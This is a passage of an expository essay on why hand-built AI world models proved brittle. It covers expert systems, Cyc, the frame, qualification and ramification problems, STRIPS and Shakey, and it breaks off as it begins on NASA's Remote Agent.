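# The brittleness of hand-built world models: expert systems, Cyc and the frame problem

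## Hand-built world models and what brittleness means

A world model represents what exists in some domain and how it changes, and a computer system uses it to predict what will happen or to choose what to do. In a hand-built world model, people have written the objects, their relations and the rules of change explicitly, in logic or a similar notation. From the late 1960s into the 1990s, much artificial intelligence research went into such models. Researchers built them into programs that planned a robot's movements or advised doctors on infections, and into Cyc, the project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense. Many of these programs were brittle, meaning that they did well on the problems their builders had in mind and badly, sometimes absurdly, on others.

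### Rules, facts and inference

A typical system of this family has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules about the domain, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. The engine is not specific to any domain, so the same one can work on rules about tax or rock strata. When the rules come from specialists and cover one narrow kind of problem, the system is called an expert system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, use a payroll program to show why it is useful to separate the two parts. An ordinary payroll program contains a lot of tax law, but its programmers fixed its inputs and outputs in advance, and they would have to recode it to get tax advice from it. If the tax rules are in a separate knowledge base, a user can ask how two more deductions would change the tax bill.

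A rule usually has the form IF some conditions hold, THEN conclude something. An ontology is the system's catalogue of the kinds of thing there are, arranged from general to specific, so that whatever holds of children also holds of daughters. Lenat (2019), in *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, has a small example that needs both. Someone searches a photo library for "someone smiling". One photo carries the caption "A man helping his daughter take her first step", which shares no useful word with the query. Slightly tidied, the everyday knowledge that connects them comes to three rules:

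- Rule 1: IF C is a child of P, THEN P loves C.
- Rule 2: IF P loves C and C reaches a milestone, THEN P becomes happy.
- Rule 3: IF P becomes happy, THEN P smiles.

The caption gives the engine the facts that the girl is the man's daughter and that she is taking her first step. In the ontology, a daughter is a kind of child and a first step is a kind of milestone, so the engine infers "the girl is a child of the man" and "the girl reaches a milestone". The first matches the IF part of Rule 1, with the man as P and the girl as C, so the engine adds the fact that the man loves the girl. That fact and the milestone satisfy Rule 2, so the engine adds that the man becomes happy. It then concludes from Rule 3 that he smiles, and the search returns the photo. The engine could also have worked backwards from the query, from smiling to happiness to love and milestones, until it reached facts it already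 had.

This is a small world model with objects, causation and time, but its treatment of time is crude. The three rules don't determine whether the man is still happy a minute later, when the girl has fallen over. The frame problem, discussed in the next section, arises from gaps like this one.

### The assumption under test

People who build such systems hope that if they specify the objects, causes and timing of a domain correctly, sound inference will make the system's behaviour dependable. Inference is sound when it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If K is everything in the knowledge base and c is a conclusion that the engine derives from it, soundness guarantees that c is true in any situation where all of K is true. This guarantee holds however long the proof is. Lenat counts it among the strengths of logic that proofs 10,000 steps long are still valid.

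Builders did not always claim that correct knowledge plus sound inference is sufficient. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat puts the Knowledge Principle first among the findings of AI. It says only that knowledge is necessary, since a program must know a great deal about its world to perform a complex task well. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, came closer to claiming sufficiency. They stated as assumptions of their project that AI had for many years understood enough about representation and inference, and that "no one has sat down and done it", though they allowed in the same paragraph that they might fail in some ways.

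Dependable behaviour requires more than soundness. The model must be correct and contain enough to answer the questions people will ask, and the engine must reach an answer while it is still useful. Someone must also restrict the system to situations in which the model holds.

Correctness is already difficult, because most everyday rules are true only by default. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. A surgeon performing heart surgery is an exception. The smiling rules have exceptions too, since some parents do not love their children and some happy people do not smile. Suppose each of the three rules holds in 95 percent of cases and the exceptions are independent. All three then hold together in 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of cases, and ten such rules in about 60 percent. A 10,000-step proof remains valid, but if every step added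 a new rule that was 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them held at once would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Sound inference guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true, so researchers later looked for other ways to reason with defaults.

The assumption is also hard to test. Whenever a system fails, a defender can reply that its builders had not specified the domain correctly. If that reply is always accepted, no failure can refute the assumption, and it is no use to anyone who has to build a system. The version worth testing is that people can specify a domain correctly, at a price somebody will pay, and can tell when they have done it.

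Most expert systems contained very little causal knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues point out that MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, had rules linking symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures. They call such systems shallow. A deep system, such as Sophie, reasons from principles about how a device works. It predicts what the device should do, compares that with what the device does, and forms hypotheses about which part has broken. A shallow system's failure is little direct evidence about carefully specified causes, since the system had none. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to avoid problems with complex causal or temporal relations, and they called a predominance of common-sense knowledge in a task "a tar pit that should be avoided". Many of the period's commercial successes therefore come from domains that did not test the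 hardest parts of the assumption.

### Brittleness

The working definition of brittleness comes from the first sentence of the 1985 Cyc paper. Lenat and colleagues write that one of the two major limitations in building large software is "its brittleness when confronted by problems that were not foreseen by its builders". (The other is the amount of human labour it takes.) They also quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had observed two years earlier that expert systems are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognize their own limitations. Brittleness, then, is sharp failure, often without warning, on problems the builders did not foresee. Scope is the range of situations they designed the system to handle.

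Everyone does worse on unfamiliar problems, but a doctor whose specialist knowledge runs out can still fall back on general knowledge, which is weaker but better than nothing. An expert system has only its specialist rules, so its performance drops abruptly when they no longer apply. The drop also comes without warning. Bobrow and colleagues note that the knowledge bases of most practical systems often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. An answer far outside the system's scope then looks the same as one well within it.

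The standard illustration of brittleness is a story that Lenat told for decades. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest version. Someone uses a program for diagnosing skin diseases on a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks whether there are spots on the body, and the user answers yes. It asks what colour they are, and the user answers reddish-brown. It then asks whether there are more spots on the trunk than elsewhere, and the user answers no. The program concludes that the patient has measles. Every answer is true of a rusty car, partly because "body" and "trunk" can also refer to parts of a car.

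The measles story is only an anecdote. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), an obituary of Lenat, places the episode in the 1980s, identifies the car as his own Chevy and adds that he loved telling the story. In his 2019 slides, the program reaches its diagnosis with 92.71 percent confidence, a figure that Panton and colleagues do not give. Lenat tells a related story in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the 1980s, in which MYCIN is asked for help with a broken bicycle and diagnoses the kind of meningitis the bicycle has. None of the tellings of the measles story names the skin program or its builders, and none includes a record of the run. The episode may well have happened as told, and rules like these would certainly permit it.

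A sceptic could also object that no clinic enters cars as patients, so the other example from Panton and colleagues is more telling, though it is also undocumented. An expert system approves a car loan to an eighteen-year-old who is listed as having held the same job for twenty years. The likely cause is a typing error, with two years or twenty months entered as twenty years, and such errors are common in any office. A clerk would have noticed that the age and the employment history were incompatible. The program had a rule that long employment means good credit, but it had no information about the age at which people start work.

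### Four ways to fail

Hand-built models fail in four main ways. Knowledge is missing, or it has gone out of date, or the inference does not finish, or the engine applies a correct rule where an unstated exception holds. (Plain mistakes, such as a wrong part number, are common too, but they do not test an assumption that begins "if people specify the domain correctly".)

Missing knowledge is the easiest fault to recognize. The fault disappears when someone adds a fact or a rule and changes nothing else. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called R1 to work out which parts a computer order needed, and a group there sorted the problems that users reported. Bobrow and colleagues list the group's categories, which include incorrect configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge and errors in the input data. A single gap in a system's knowledge is weak evidence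 against the assumption, because every large program has gaps. The evidence would be much stronger if new cases kept exposing gaps at the same rate after years of additions.

Unstated exceptions are harder to anticipate. Lenat and colleagues describe an expert who gives a medical system this rule: if the doctor asks the patient "do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. Nothing is actually "wrong" with the rule, they write, and it may work in many cases. But it fails on questions that patients lie about, such as insanity in the family. The builders then add an "unless" clause, which requires a list of everything a patient might lie about, and they will probably leave something out.

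The expert overlooked the exception because people read the rule with everything they already know about doctors, patients and embarrassment. The program has none of this knowledge. Lenat and colleagues rewrite the rule as it appears to the program: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C). Nobody reading that version would think of lying. Their remedy was to tie each term to general knowledge about communication and memory, from which Cyc could generate exceptions by itself, such as the patient misunderstanding the question, the doctor mishearing the reply, or the patient misremembering. But they conceded that one could always go a level deeper and find more exceptions, each less likely. Logicians call this the qualification problem. Taking a case back to the expert can show whether the failure is of this kind, rather than one of missing knowledge in general. If the expert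 still stands by the rule and wants only to add an "unless", the rule was correct as people understand rules, and the exception caused the failure. The rusty car passes that test, because a dermatologist would keep the rule about reddish-brown spots and add only that the patient has to be alive.

Lists of exceptions also go out of date as new illnesses become embarrassing and old taboos fade. Sometimes a whole knowledge base becomes obsolete at once. Bobrow and colleagues describe a Xerox team that spent three months on Darn, a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit that was taking up 30 to 50 percent of the repair group's resources. The project then stopped for three months. By the time the team came back, the company had replaced the disk with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board. The knowledge base was no longer useful, though its rules were presumably still true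 of the old disk. One could measure this kind of failure by running an unmaintained system on fresh problems from successive years and comparing its scores. Panton and colleagues describe how Cyc's developers later dealt with part of the problem by leaving quickly changing data, such as share prices, in outside databases that the program could consult. That works for figures that somebody else keeps current, but not for rules.

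The last way these models fail is by taking too long to reason. With 1,000 individuals in the knowledge base, a rule with three variables has up to a billion possible matches, and each new conclusion can trigger further rules. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no program can always determine in finite time whether a statement follows from a set of premises. Early in the Cyc project, Lenat and colleagues warned that a request for a single value could start a cascade of processing that "might take minutes (or longer!)", and they gave their language a way to limit the effort. Ten years on, Lenat reported that the project had given up completeness of inference, the guarantee that an engine finds every conclusion that follows, in exchange for expressiveness and efficiency. Slowness most affected deep systems like Sophie, which were the richest in causal knowledge and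 are the ones the assumption is really about. Bobrow and colleagues judged them usually too slow for real applications and fit only for research.

An inference engine returns no answer whether it runs out of time or its knowledge base lacks the necessary information. To distinguish the two, a researcher can check by hand that the answer follows from the knowledge base, then give the engine more time. If it then produces the answer, the knowledge base already contained the necessary information.

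### Anecdotes and tests

Famous failures show that a certain kind of failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody recorded the runs that went well and people pass on the cases that make a good story. The teller may also have a stake in the story's message. Lenat told the measles story to explain why AI needed common sense, and he was raising money and recruiting staff to supply it. This does not make the story false.

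A test on unseen problems can measure how often a system fails. Someone other than the builders draws a sample from a stated population of problems, the builders freeze the system before seeing the sample, and the testers count every result. The sample need not be huge, but it should be larger than people tend to expect. If a system solves all of ten randomly drawn problems, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If it solves all of a hundred, that upper limit falls to about 3 percent.

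By that standard, the builders' own test suites are weak evidence too, in this case for the systems. Bobrow and colleagues recommend that a project collect five to ten test cases at the start, use them to draw out what the experts know, and then check the program against them as it grows. This is sensible engineering, but passing shows only that the program can solve problems its builders foresaw in detail, and brittleness concerns problems they did not foresee in this way. Even cases the builders have never seen do not measure brittleness if they all come from the middle of the program's scope. A skin-disease program could diagnose a thousand new patients correctly and still diagnose measles when given data about a Chevrolet.

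## 1969 to 1980: the frame, qualification and ramification problems

Lenat's rules about the smiling father did not cover how long he stays happy. To represent that, a program needs a notation in which a fact can be true at one moment and false the next. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) developed one in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. When they applied it to a telephone call, they ran into two problems that logicians then worked on for decades.

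### What McCarthy and Hayes wanted from logic

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action will achieve its goal. They split the work into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts represented. The heuristic part is the method for finding that solution.

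Their paper deals only with the epistemological part. To keep search out of it, they imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me". A person gives the program a proof one step at a time. The program checks each step, and if the proof shows that it ought to do something, it does it. Because the program doesn't search for plans, it can't fail by running out of search time. So if no proof exists that a good plan will work, the fault must lie in the facts and rules.

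A robot of this kind would act only on what it could prove. This is close to the most extreme form of the hope that correct specification and sound inference will produce dependable behaviour. McCarthy and Hayes wrote that defining even a naive common-sense view of the world precisely enough for a computer to act on it was "a very difficult task in itself".

### Situations, fluents and results

McCarthy and Hayes used a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write down a complete state, so a program has only some facts about a situation and deduces others from them. A fluent is a property that can change from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. Each fluent takes the situation as one of its arguments, so raining(x, s) is true when it is raining at place x in situation s. The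 situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s is written result(p, a, s).

Under one of their axioms, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from opening it with that key.

The program can also reason about actions that nobody carries out. McCarthy and Hayes describe a Mr Smith who has an offer of $250 for his car. He is not going to accept it, so much about the situation after the sale is undetermined, such as how quickly he would get back to his office. The program can still work out enough to conclude that he should keep the car. Planning depends on comparing possible futures in this way, even though at most one of them will happen.

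McCarthy and Hayes admitted that the notation is an idealization. It assumes that an action leads to one definite situation, but an action that a person would never take does so only within some chosen representation. For example, a man asked how he would feel tonight if he challenged someone to a duel tomorrow might reply that it depends on how he came to do it, since a drug that made him belligerent would leave him in a different state from words that popped out of his mouth. McCarthy and Hayes called this a blemish, though it matters little when reasoning about safes.

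### The telephone call

In their main example, one person looks up another's number and rings him. With names in place of their letters, Ann wants to talk to Bob. In the starting situation, S0, Ann has a telephone and a phone book, Bob's number is in the book, and Bob is at home. There are two rules:

- Look-up rule: IF Ann has a phone book and Bob's number is in it, THEN after looking it up she knows the number.
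- Dialling rule: IF Bob is at home and Ann has a telephone, THEN after she dials his number the two are in conversation.

Ann plans to look up the number and then dial it. Call the situation after the look-up S1. By the look-up rule, Ann knows the number in S1. To apply the dialling rule there, the program must also prove that Bob is at home and Ann has a telephone in S1, but the premises give these facts only for the initial situation, S0. They don't rule out Bob leaving the house or the telephone disappearing during the look-up. So there is no proof that the plan will work, and the Missouri program would be right to do nothing.

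McCarthy and Hayes repaired the example by adding to the look-up rule that, after Ann looks up the number, Bob is still where he was and she still has whatever she had. This allowed them to complete the proof. They were unhappy with the repair, which they called "quite ad hoc", because a longer plan would need similar additions for every action.

### A robot that moves and paints

The same gap appears in an even smaller world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses an object that someone can paint and move, and it is easy to write the example out in full. A robot can move a block to a place and paint a block a colour. There is only one robot, so its name can be left out of result. Two effect axioms give what each action changes:

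- Moving: location(x, result(move(x, p), s)) = p
- Painting: colour(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c

Two axioms describe the effects of a robot's actions. After the robot moves x to p, x is at p, and after it paints x with colour c, x has colour c. In situation S0, block B is red and on the table. The robot moves B to the shelf, which leads to situation S1 = result(move(B, shelf), S0). The moving axiom gives location(B, S1) = shelf, but neither axiom gives B's colour in S1.

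These axioms and starting facts do not determine B's colour in S1. They could all be true in a world where every block turns green when the robot moves it. In that world, blocks arrive where the robot puts them, painted blocks take the colour of the paint, and B starts out red on the table, but B is green in S1. Sound inference cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so it cannot yield "B is red". It cannot yield "B is green" either, because the axioms and starting facts are also true in an ordinary world, where blocks keep their colour when moved.

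The missing statements are frame axioms. A frame axiom states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. This world needs four:

- Moving keeps all colours: colour(y, result(move(x, p), s)) = colour(y, s)
- Painting keeps all locations: location(y, result(paint(x, c), s)) = location(y, s)
- Moving keeps other blocks' locations: IF y ≠ x, THEN location(y, result(move(x, p), s)) = location(y, s)
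- Painting keeps other blocks' colours: IF y ≠ x, THEN colour(y, result(paint(x, c), s)) = colour(y, s)

By the axiom that moving keeps all colours, B has the same colour in S1 as in S0. It is therefore still red, which excludes the world where blocks turn green. The two axioms about other blocks are easy to forget because moving does change locations, but without them the program cannot rule out that moving B to the shelf also moves block C to the garden.

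### Counting the frame axioms

Two actions and two fluents needed four frame axioms. McCarthy and Hayes wrote that, in general, n actions and m fluents might need mn of them. Later authors usually double that figure, because many fluents are either true or false and can need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. For example, when the robot paints a block, the block stays clear if nothing was on top of it and stays covered if something was. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025), a set of course slides, puts the worst case at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. Ten actions and 20 fluents would then need up to 400 frame axioms, and a household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents would need up to 200,000.

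Effect axioms are far fewer, because most actions change very little. If each of the ten actions makes two fluents true or false, the builder writes about twenty effect axioms and then up to twenty times as many frame axioms saying that a fluent did not change. Many of these say things nobody would think to say. Soutchanski lists some events that do not change an object's colour, including opening a door, turning on a light and "electing a new prime minister". The system is also awkward to extend, because an eleventh action requires up to forty more frame axioms and the builder must go through every fluent to find them.

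The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a frame axiom for every case. McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching a number of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action only by the fluents it changes, with a general presumption that the others stay as they were. They borrowed the idea from programming languages, where assigning a new value to one variable leaves the rest alone. The robot planner STRIPS took a similar course in 1971. Much later, the logician Raymond Reiter found a form that, by Soutchanski's count, needs roughly one axiom per fluent and one per action, or about 30 in place of 400. It works for simple actions that happen one at a time. (Philosophers, as Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains, stretched the name to cover much broader objections to computer models of the mind, among them the problem of how a reasoner finds what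 is relevant.)

The frame problem in this original sense is fairly weak evidence against hand-built world models. In the telephone example, seven plausible premises do not entail an obvious conclusion, but adding frame axioms fixes this. The list of axioms is long and dull but finite, and a computer can write most of it if the builder knows all the effects of every action.

### The rowboat

The robot's moving axiom lacks companion axioms, but its worse defect is that it has no conditions. It therefore implies that the robot succeeds even if somebody has nailed the block to the table. McCarthy and Hayes noticed the same problem in their telephone example. Someone may have torn the page out of the phone book or inked out the number, the telephone company may have misprinted it, or Bob may have got his telephone too recently to be listed. Ann may be blind, the telephone system may be out of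 order, or Bob may suddenly be taken ill. The builder can exclude each of these with a further condition, but, as they write, "we can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish".

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy used a rowboat to explain what he called the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition a rule depends on. Someone can use a rowboat to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, he wrote, and anyone can still think of a requirement that it leaves out.

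It may seem that a large enough knowledge base would solve this, since missing oars are just one more fact about boats. To see why it would not, compare two ways of writing the rule:

- Short rule: IF there is a rowboat, THEN people can cross the river.
- Long rule: IF there is a rowboat, and it has oars, and the oars fit the rowlocks, and the hull has no leak, and so on, THEN people can cross the river.

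The short rule is false for any boat without oars. Adding knowledge does not correct it, because ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows from any larger set. Suppose the builders add that this boat has no oars and that nobody can cross in a boat without oars. The engine can now prove that people cannot cross, but it can still prove that they can, because it still has the short rule and the fact that there is a boat. These conclusions contradict each other, and in standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

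The long rule avoids the contradiction but is still not true, because the list of exceptions has no end. The engine can also use the rule only after establishing every condition in it, so each exception the builders add is one more thing to check about this particular boat. As exceptions accumulate, the knowledge base therefore supports fewer conclusions about crossing rivers, unless it also gains facts about individual boats.

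More knowledge can help if the engine can let an exception override a general rule. Lenat and colleagues were counting on this to rescue their rule about patients' answers. But the engine then needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which it can withdraw an earlier conclusion when it gets new information, and adding knowledge to a monotonic logic does not make it nonmonotonic.

### The missionaries, the cannibals and the bridge

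McCarthy's other example is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river with a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can all six get across?

AI researchers liked the missionaries and cannibals puzzle because it can be described so compactly. In a representation that McCarthy takes from Saul Amarel, three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 triples, some of which the rules forbid, so a program can search them all almost instantly. The triples record where the boat is but not its condition, so this world model cannot represent a leak or any other fault in the boat.

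McCarthy asked what justifies the step from the English text to the three digits. The text leaves out some ordinary knowledge, such as the frame axiom that rowing across a river leaves the number of missionaries unchanged. But even with all such knowledge added, the three digits do not follow. He imagined giving the puzzle to a man who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. You object that the puzzle mentions no bridge, and he replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge". You rule out bridges, and he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, or letting some of the party hang on to the outside of the boat. When you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might have a leak or no oars. You rule those out too, and he suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

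The man's objections are tiresome but logically sound. The text doesn't rule out a bridge, which would provide another way to cross, or a leak, which could stop the boat from crossing. McCarthy wrote that it would be "cheating" to add a sentence to the puzzle saying that there is no other way to cross and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People solve the puzzle without such a sentence by following a convention that nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what its text mentions or what follows from the text and common sense.

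McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, turns that convention into a formal rule by which a program may assume that nothing prevents an action unless its facts imply that something does. The axiom for moving blocks becomes "x is on y after the robot moves x onto y, unless something prevents it." Separate sentences list the possible obstacles, such as another object sitting on x. If the builder thinks of a new obstacle, he adds a sentence and leaves the axiom alone. Logicians later found faults in circumscription and tried other rules, but all of them give up the certainty that the Missouri program depended on, where true premises guaranteed true conclusions. A conclusion by circumscription is a conjecture, and McCarthy said it is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. The convention guarantees this in a puzzle, but he noted that a sensible person beside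 a real river would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis and perhaps go and look.

Some people had suggested using probabilities instead, because a bridge is unlikely. McCarthy and Hayes had already objected that nobody ordinarily has the information to assign such probabilities. McCarthy added that we settle on the normal reading, without bridges or sea monsters, before we think of any of these possibilities, so we never give them probabilities. This reasoning seems right for puzzles but less convincing for real boats. Someone who hires out rowboats could find from his records that one trip in two hundred goes wrong, without listing any causes. He could use that figure to judge how far to trust the short rule in general, but it wouldn't help him with a boat that has just lost an oar, because for that he needs to know what oars do.

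### The pen in the box

The robot's frame axiom that moving one object leaves the others where they were is false in many ordinary rooms, because it fails when the moved object has something inside it. Course slides from Radboud University use the example of a briefcase with a pen in it, and slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) use a bus, whose passengers move with it.

Suppose the robot carries a box with a pen in it from the kitchen to the garage. McCarthy and Hayes had a fluent for being in something, with the law that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. In S0 the pen is in the box and the box is in the kitchen, so the pen is in the kitchen. After the move, the effect axiom puts the box in the garage. Under the frame axiom for other objects, the pen stays in whatever it was in before, so it is still in the box and still in the kitchen. But the box is in the garage,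 so by the law the pen is in the garage too. If the knowledge base also contains the fact that nothing is in two rooms at once, it is now contradictory, although every rule in it looked reasonable.

Something must be given up, and logic does not determine what. The pen may have travelled with the box and no longer be in the kitchen, or it may have fallen out and no longer be in the box. Both possibilities are consistent with the law about being in things and the fact about rooms. Anyone who has carried a box knows that the contents normally move with it, but this is causal knowledge. The law only relates facts that hold at the same moment and does not specify which changes cause which.

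Logicians call the problem of representing an action's indirect effects the ramification problem. When a robot moves a box with a pen in it, the pen moves too. The builder can handle this case by adding an axiom that moving a box also moves whatever is in it, and by restricting the frame axiom to things that are not in the box. But the robot may also push the box, tip it over or post it, and each of those actions needs its own list of what happens to the pen. If the pen leaks when the box is upside down, the papers underneath need an entry as well. McCarthy and Hayes came close to the problem when they observed that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances are dependent in others, but they did not pursue it.

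The solution to the frame problem in Soutchanski's slides takes a lot for granted. It requires the builder to have already worked out every indirect effect and written it into the effect axioms, which he calls "a strong assumption", and it ignores all "minor" qualifications. The frame axioms then take little extra work, provided that somebody has dealt with the indirect effects and qualifications by hand.

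### Failures in a working system

In the frame problem, the builder knows everything the program needs and wants a shorter way to write it. In the ramification problem, he may know a general law, such as that contents move with their container, but still has to work out the effects of each particular action from it. In the qualification problem, he does not know what he has left out and would always have more to add.

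The resulting failures also differ. If the builder forgets a frame axiom, the engine cannot infer the block's colour, and adding the missing sentence fixes the problem. If he writes all the frame axioms, inference may take too long. Following 20 fluents through a 50-step plan may require 1,000 small deductions, nearly all of them showing only that something stayed the same.

An indirect effect can cause several kinds of failure, depending on how the program handles persistence. If no frame axiom covers the pen, the engine can't infer where the pen is. If the program keeps a list of current facts and changes only those mentioned in an action's description, the pen's entry goes out of date when the box leaves the kitchen, and the robot will look for the pen in the kitchen. If the program has a frame axiom for all other objects, the failure is that the axiom lacks an exception for the pen.

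The qualification problem leads directly to unstated exceptions, which appear without warning. A robot may take hold of a block that is nailed down, with a valid proof that the block will move. This problem bears most on whether people can tell when they have specified a domain correctly, because nothing in the knowledge base shows when the list of conditions is complete. A builder can complete the list only by controlling the system's environment, for instance by giving the robot a room where nothing is nailed down.

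## 1971 to 1999: planners and spacecraft in closed domains

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey, a robot that drove from room to room and pushed boxes. Its planning program, STRIPS, used a hand-built world model, as did the Remote Agent, a NASA program that controlled part of a spacecraft in May 1999. Both worked in closed domains, where the builders knew which objects existed and had some control over most of what could happen to them. The two systems are the strongest evidence that hand-built models can be dependable.

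### STRIPS

SRI already had a planner, written by Cordell Green, that followed McCarthy and Hayes in turning each planning problem into a theorem about situations, so it needed frame axioms. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program of that name was finished, pointed out that whenever Green's planner evaluated a robot move, it might have to prove again that a box was still in its old place. Nilsson and Fikes proposed describing an action only by what it changes and assuming that everything else stays the same.

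A world model in STRIPS is a list of logical sentences about one situation. Each action has a precondition, which must follow from the list before the robot can act. It also has a delete list of sentences that may stop being true and an add list of sentences that become true. In an example from the journal paper, Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, the robot is at place a, box 1 is at b, box 2 at c and box 3 at d. The goal is to bring the three boxes together. One useful action is to push box 2 from c to b:

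- Precondition: the robot is at c, and box 2 is at c.
- Delete list: the robot is at c; box 2 is at c.
- Add list: the robot is at b; box 2 is at b.

The robot starts at a, so it must first go to c. When it pushes the box, the program deletes two sentences from its list and adds two new ones. "Box 1 is at b" and "box 3 is at d" stay on the list. The world with ten actions and 20 fluents, which needed up to 400 frame axioms, now needs none.

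STRIPS uses logic only to check whether a goal or a precondition follows from the current list. When it can't prove the goal, it looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, then makes that action's precondition the next goal. For the three boxes it found a four-step plan: go to c, push box 2 to b, go to d, push box 3 to b. Green's planner had solved only an easier version that takes two steps.

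Fikes and Nilsson also tried three tasks in a model of four rooms and a corridor, and STRIPS solved each in about one to two minutes. In its plan for turning on a light switch high on a wall, the robot climbs onto a box, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch and climbs back on. The search worked, but the real robot could not climb boxes or work switches, so the plan could not be used to test whether the model was true.

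### What the rule gives up

Under this rule, an indirect effect is easy to miss, such as a pen moving with its box when the box is pushed from the kitchen to the garage. Fikes and Nilsson's partial remedy was to divide sentences into basic and derived ones, and to record which basic sentences each derived one depended on. A builder could make "the pen is in the box" and "the box is in the kitchen" basic, and let the program derive that the pen is in the kitchen. When the push deletes the box's old location, the derived sentence also becomes invalid, and the program can work out that the pen is in the garage. But this works only if the builder thought about containers when choosing the basic sentences. It doesn't help with a pen that lies on the floor in front of the box and gets swept along.

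Preconditions have the same weakness, because STRIPS treats each list as complete. To go through a door, the robot must be on the floor, next to the door and in one of the two rooms it connects, but the door doesn't have to be open. This does no harm where all the doorways are open, but in a building with doors that close, STRIPS would plan a route through a closed one and then list the robot as being in the next room. McCarthy wanted a program to treat "nothing prevents it" as a conjecture, but STRIPS doesn't record that assumption anywhere, so it cannot withdraw it.

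Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". They added that STRIPS allowed only one action at a time, treated actions as instantaneous and assumed that nothing changed except through the robot's own plan. Even so, most research on automatic planning built on STRIPS for many years.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues made the same pattern into a standard, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that different planners could compete on the same problems. In PDDL the push action looks like this:

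```
(:action push
  :parameters (?box ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (at ?box ?from))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from)) (not (at ?box ?from))
               (robot-at ?to) (at ?box ?to)))
```

In PDDL, the effects marked "not" are the old delete list, and the rest are the add list. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same. The description of the starting situation normally follows the closed-world assumption, so anything not stated is assumed to be false. Later versions added numbers and durations. Researchers now often ask language models to write planning models in PDDL.

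### Shakey's rooms

SRI's reports on the robot Shakey, collected in Nilsson (1984), *Shakey the Robot*, describe its first environment as "real, but contrived". The objects were specially made blocks and wedges with flat sides, each surface painted a single colour. Regular overhead lighting, pale walls and a pale floor removed nearly all shadows. The team chose floor tiles with no visible markings and put a dark strip along the bottom of the walls, which were otherwise about as bright as the floor. They first painted some surfaces black for contrast, but black reflected too little light for the range-finder, so they switched to red, which looked dark to the camera but reflected enough light.

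All this made it much easier for the camera to supply the facts the model needed, such as where a box was. Rodney Brooks later made such preparation central to his case against robots of this type.

Fikes and Nilsson recalled in their retrospective that even in these rooms, the result of an action often differed from the planner's prediction. Shakey therefore had a separate program to monitor its plans. For each point in a plan, the program worked out which facts had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed, and ignored the rest. After every step, it checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the last step could go ahead, then the last two, and so on back through the plan.

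In the three-box plan, suppose the robot is pushing box 3 from d to b, but the box slips away at d and the robot arrives at b alone. The goal is not yet true, and the robot can't carry out the last step, pushing box 3, because it is not at d. But it can carry out the last two steps, going back to d and pushing the box again, because it is at b with boxes 1 and 2, and box 3 is still at d. If somebody has meanwhile carried box 3 to b, the goal is true and the robot stops. If the box is somewhere else, no part of the plan fits and STRIPS makes a new one.

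Repeating a failed step is a good way to handle unlisted preconditions, because the robot can try a push again without knowing why it failed. But this depends on accurate observation, and the monitor made no allowance for sensor errors. It could also repeat a step that would never succeed, such as pushing a box that was nailed down.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was not very impressed by how dependable the whole robot was. In *Shakey the robot* (1998), he wrote that it could make and carry out a plan to move blocks "on a very good day", over a period of hours.

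### The Remote Agent's models

The Remote Agent had a much harder job because it shared control of Deep Space 1, a probe NASA launched in October 1998. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three parts. A planner made a timetable from goals such as spending an hour a day finding the craft's position from pictures of asteroids. An executive sent commands to carry out the timetable. A diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out what state the equipment was in and suggested repairs.

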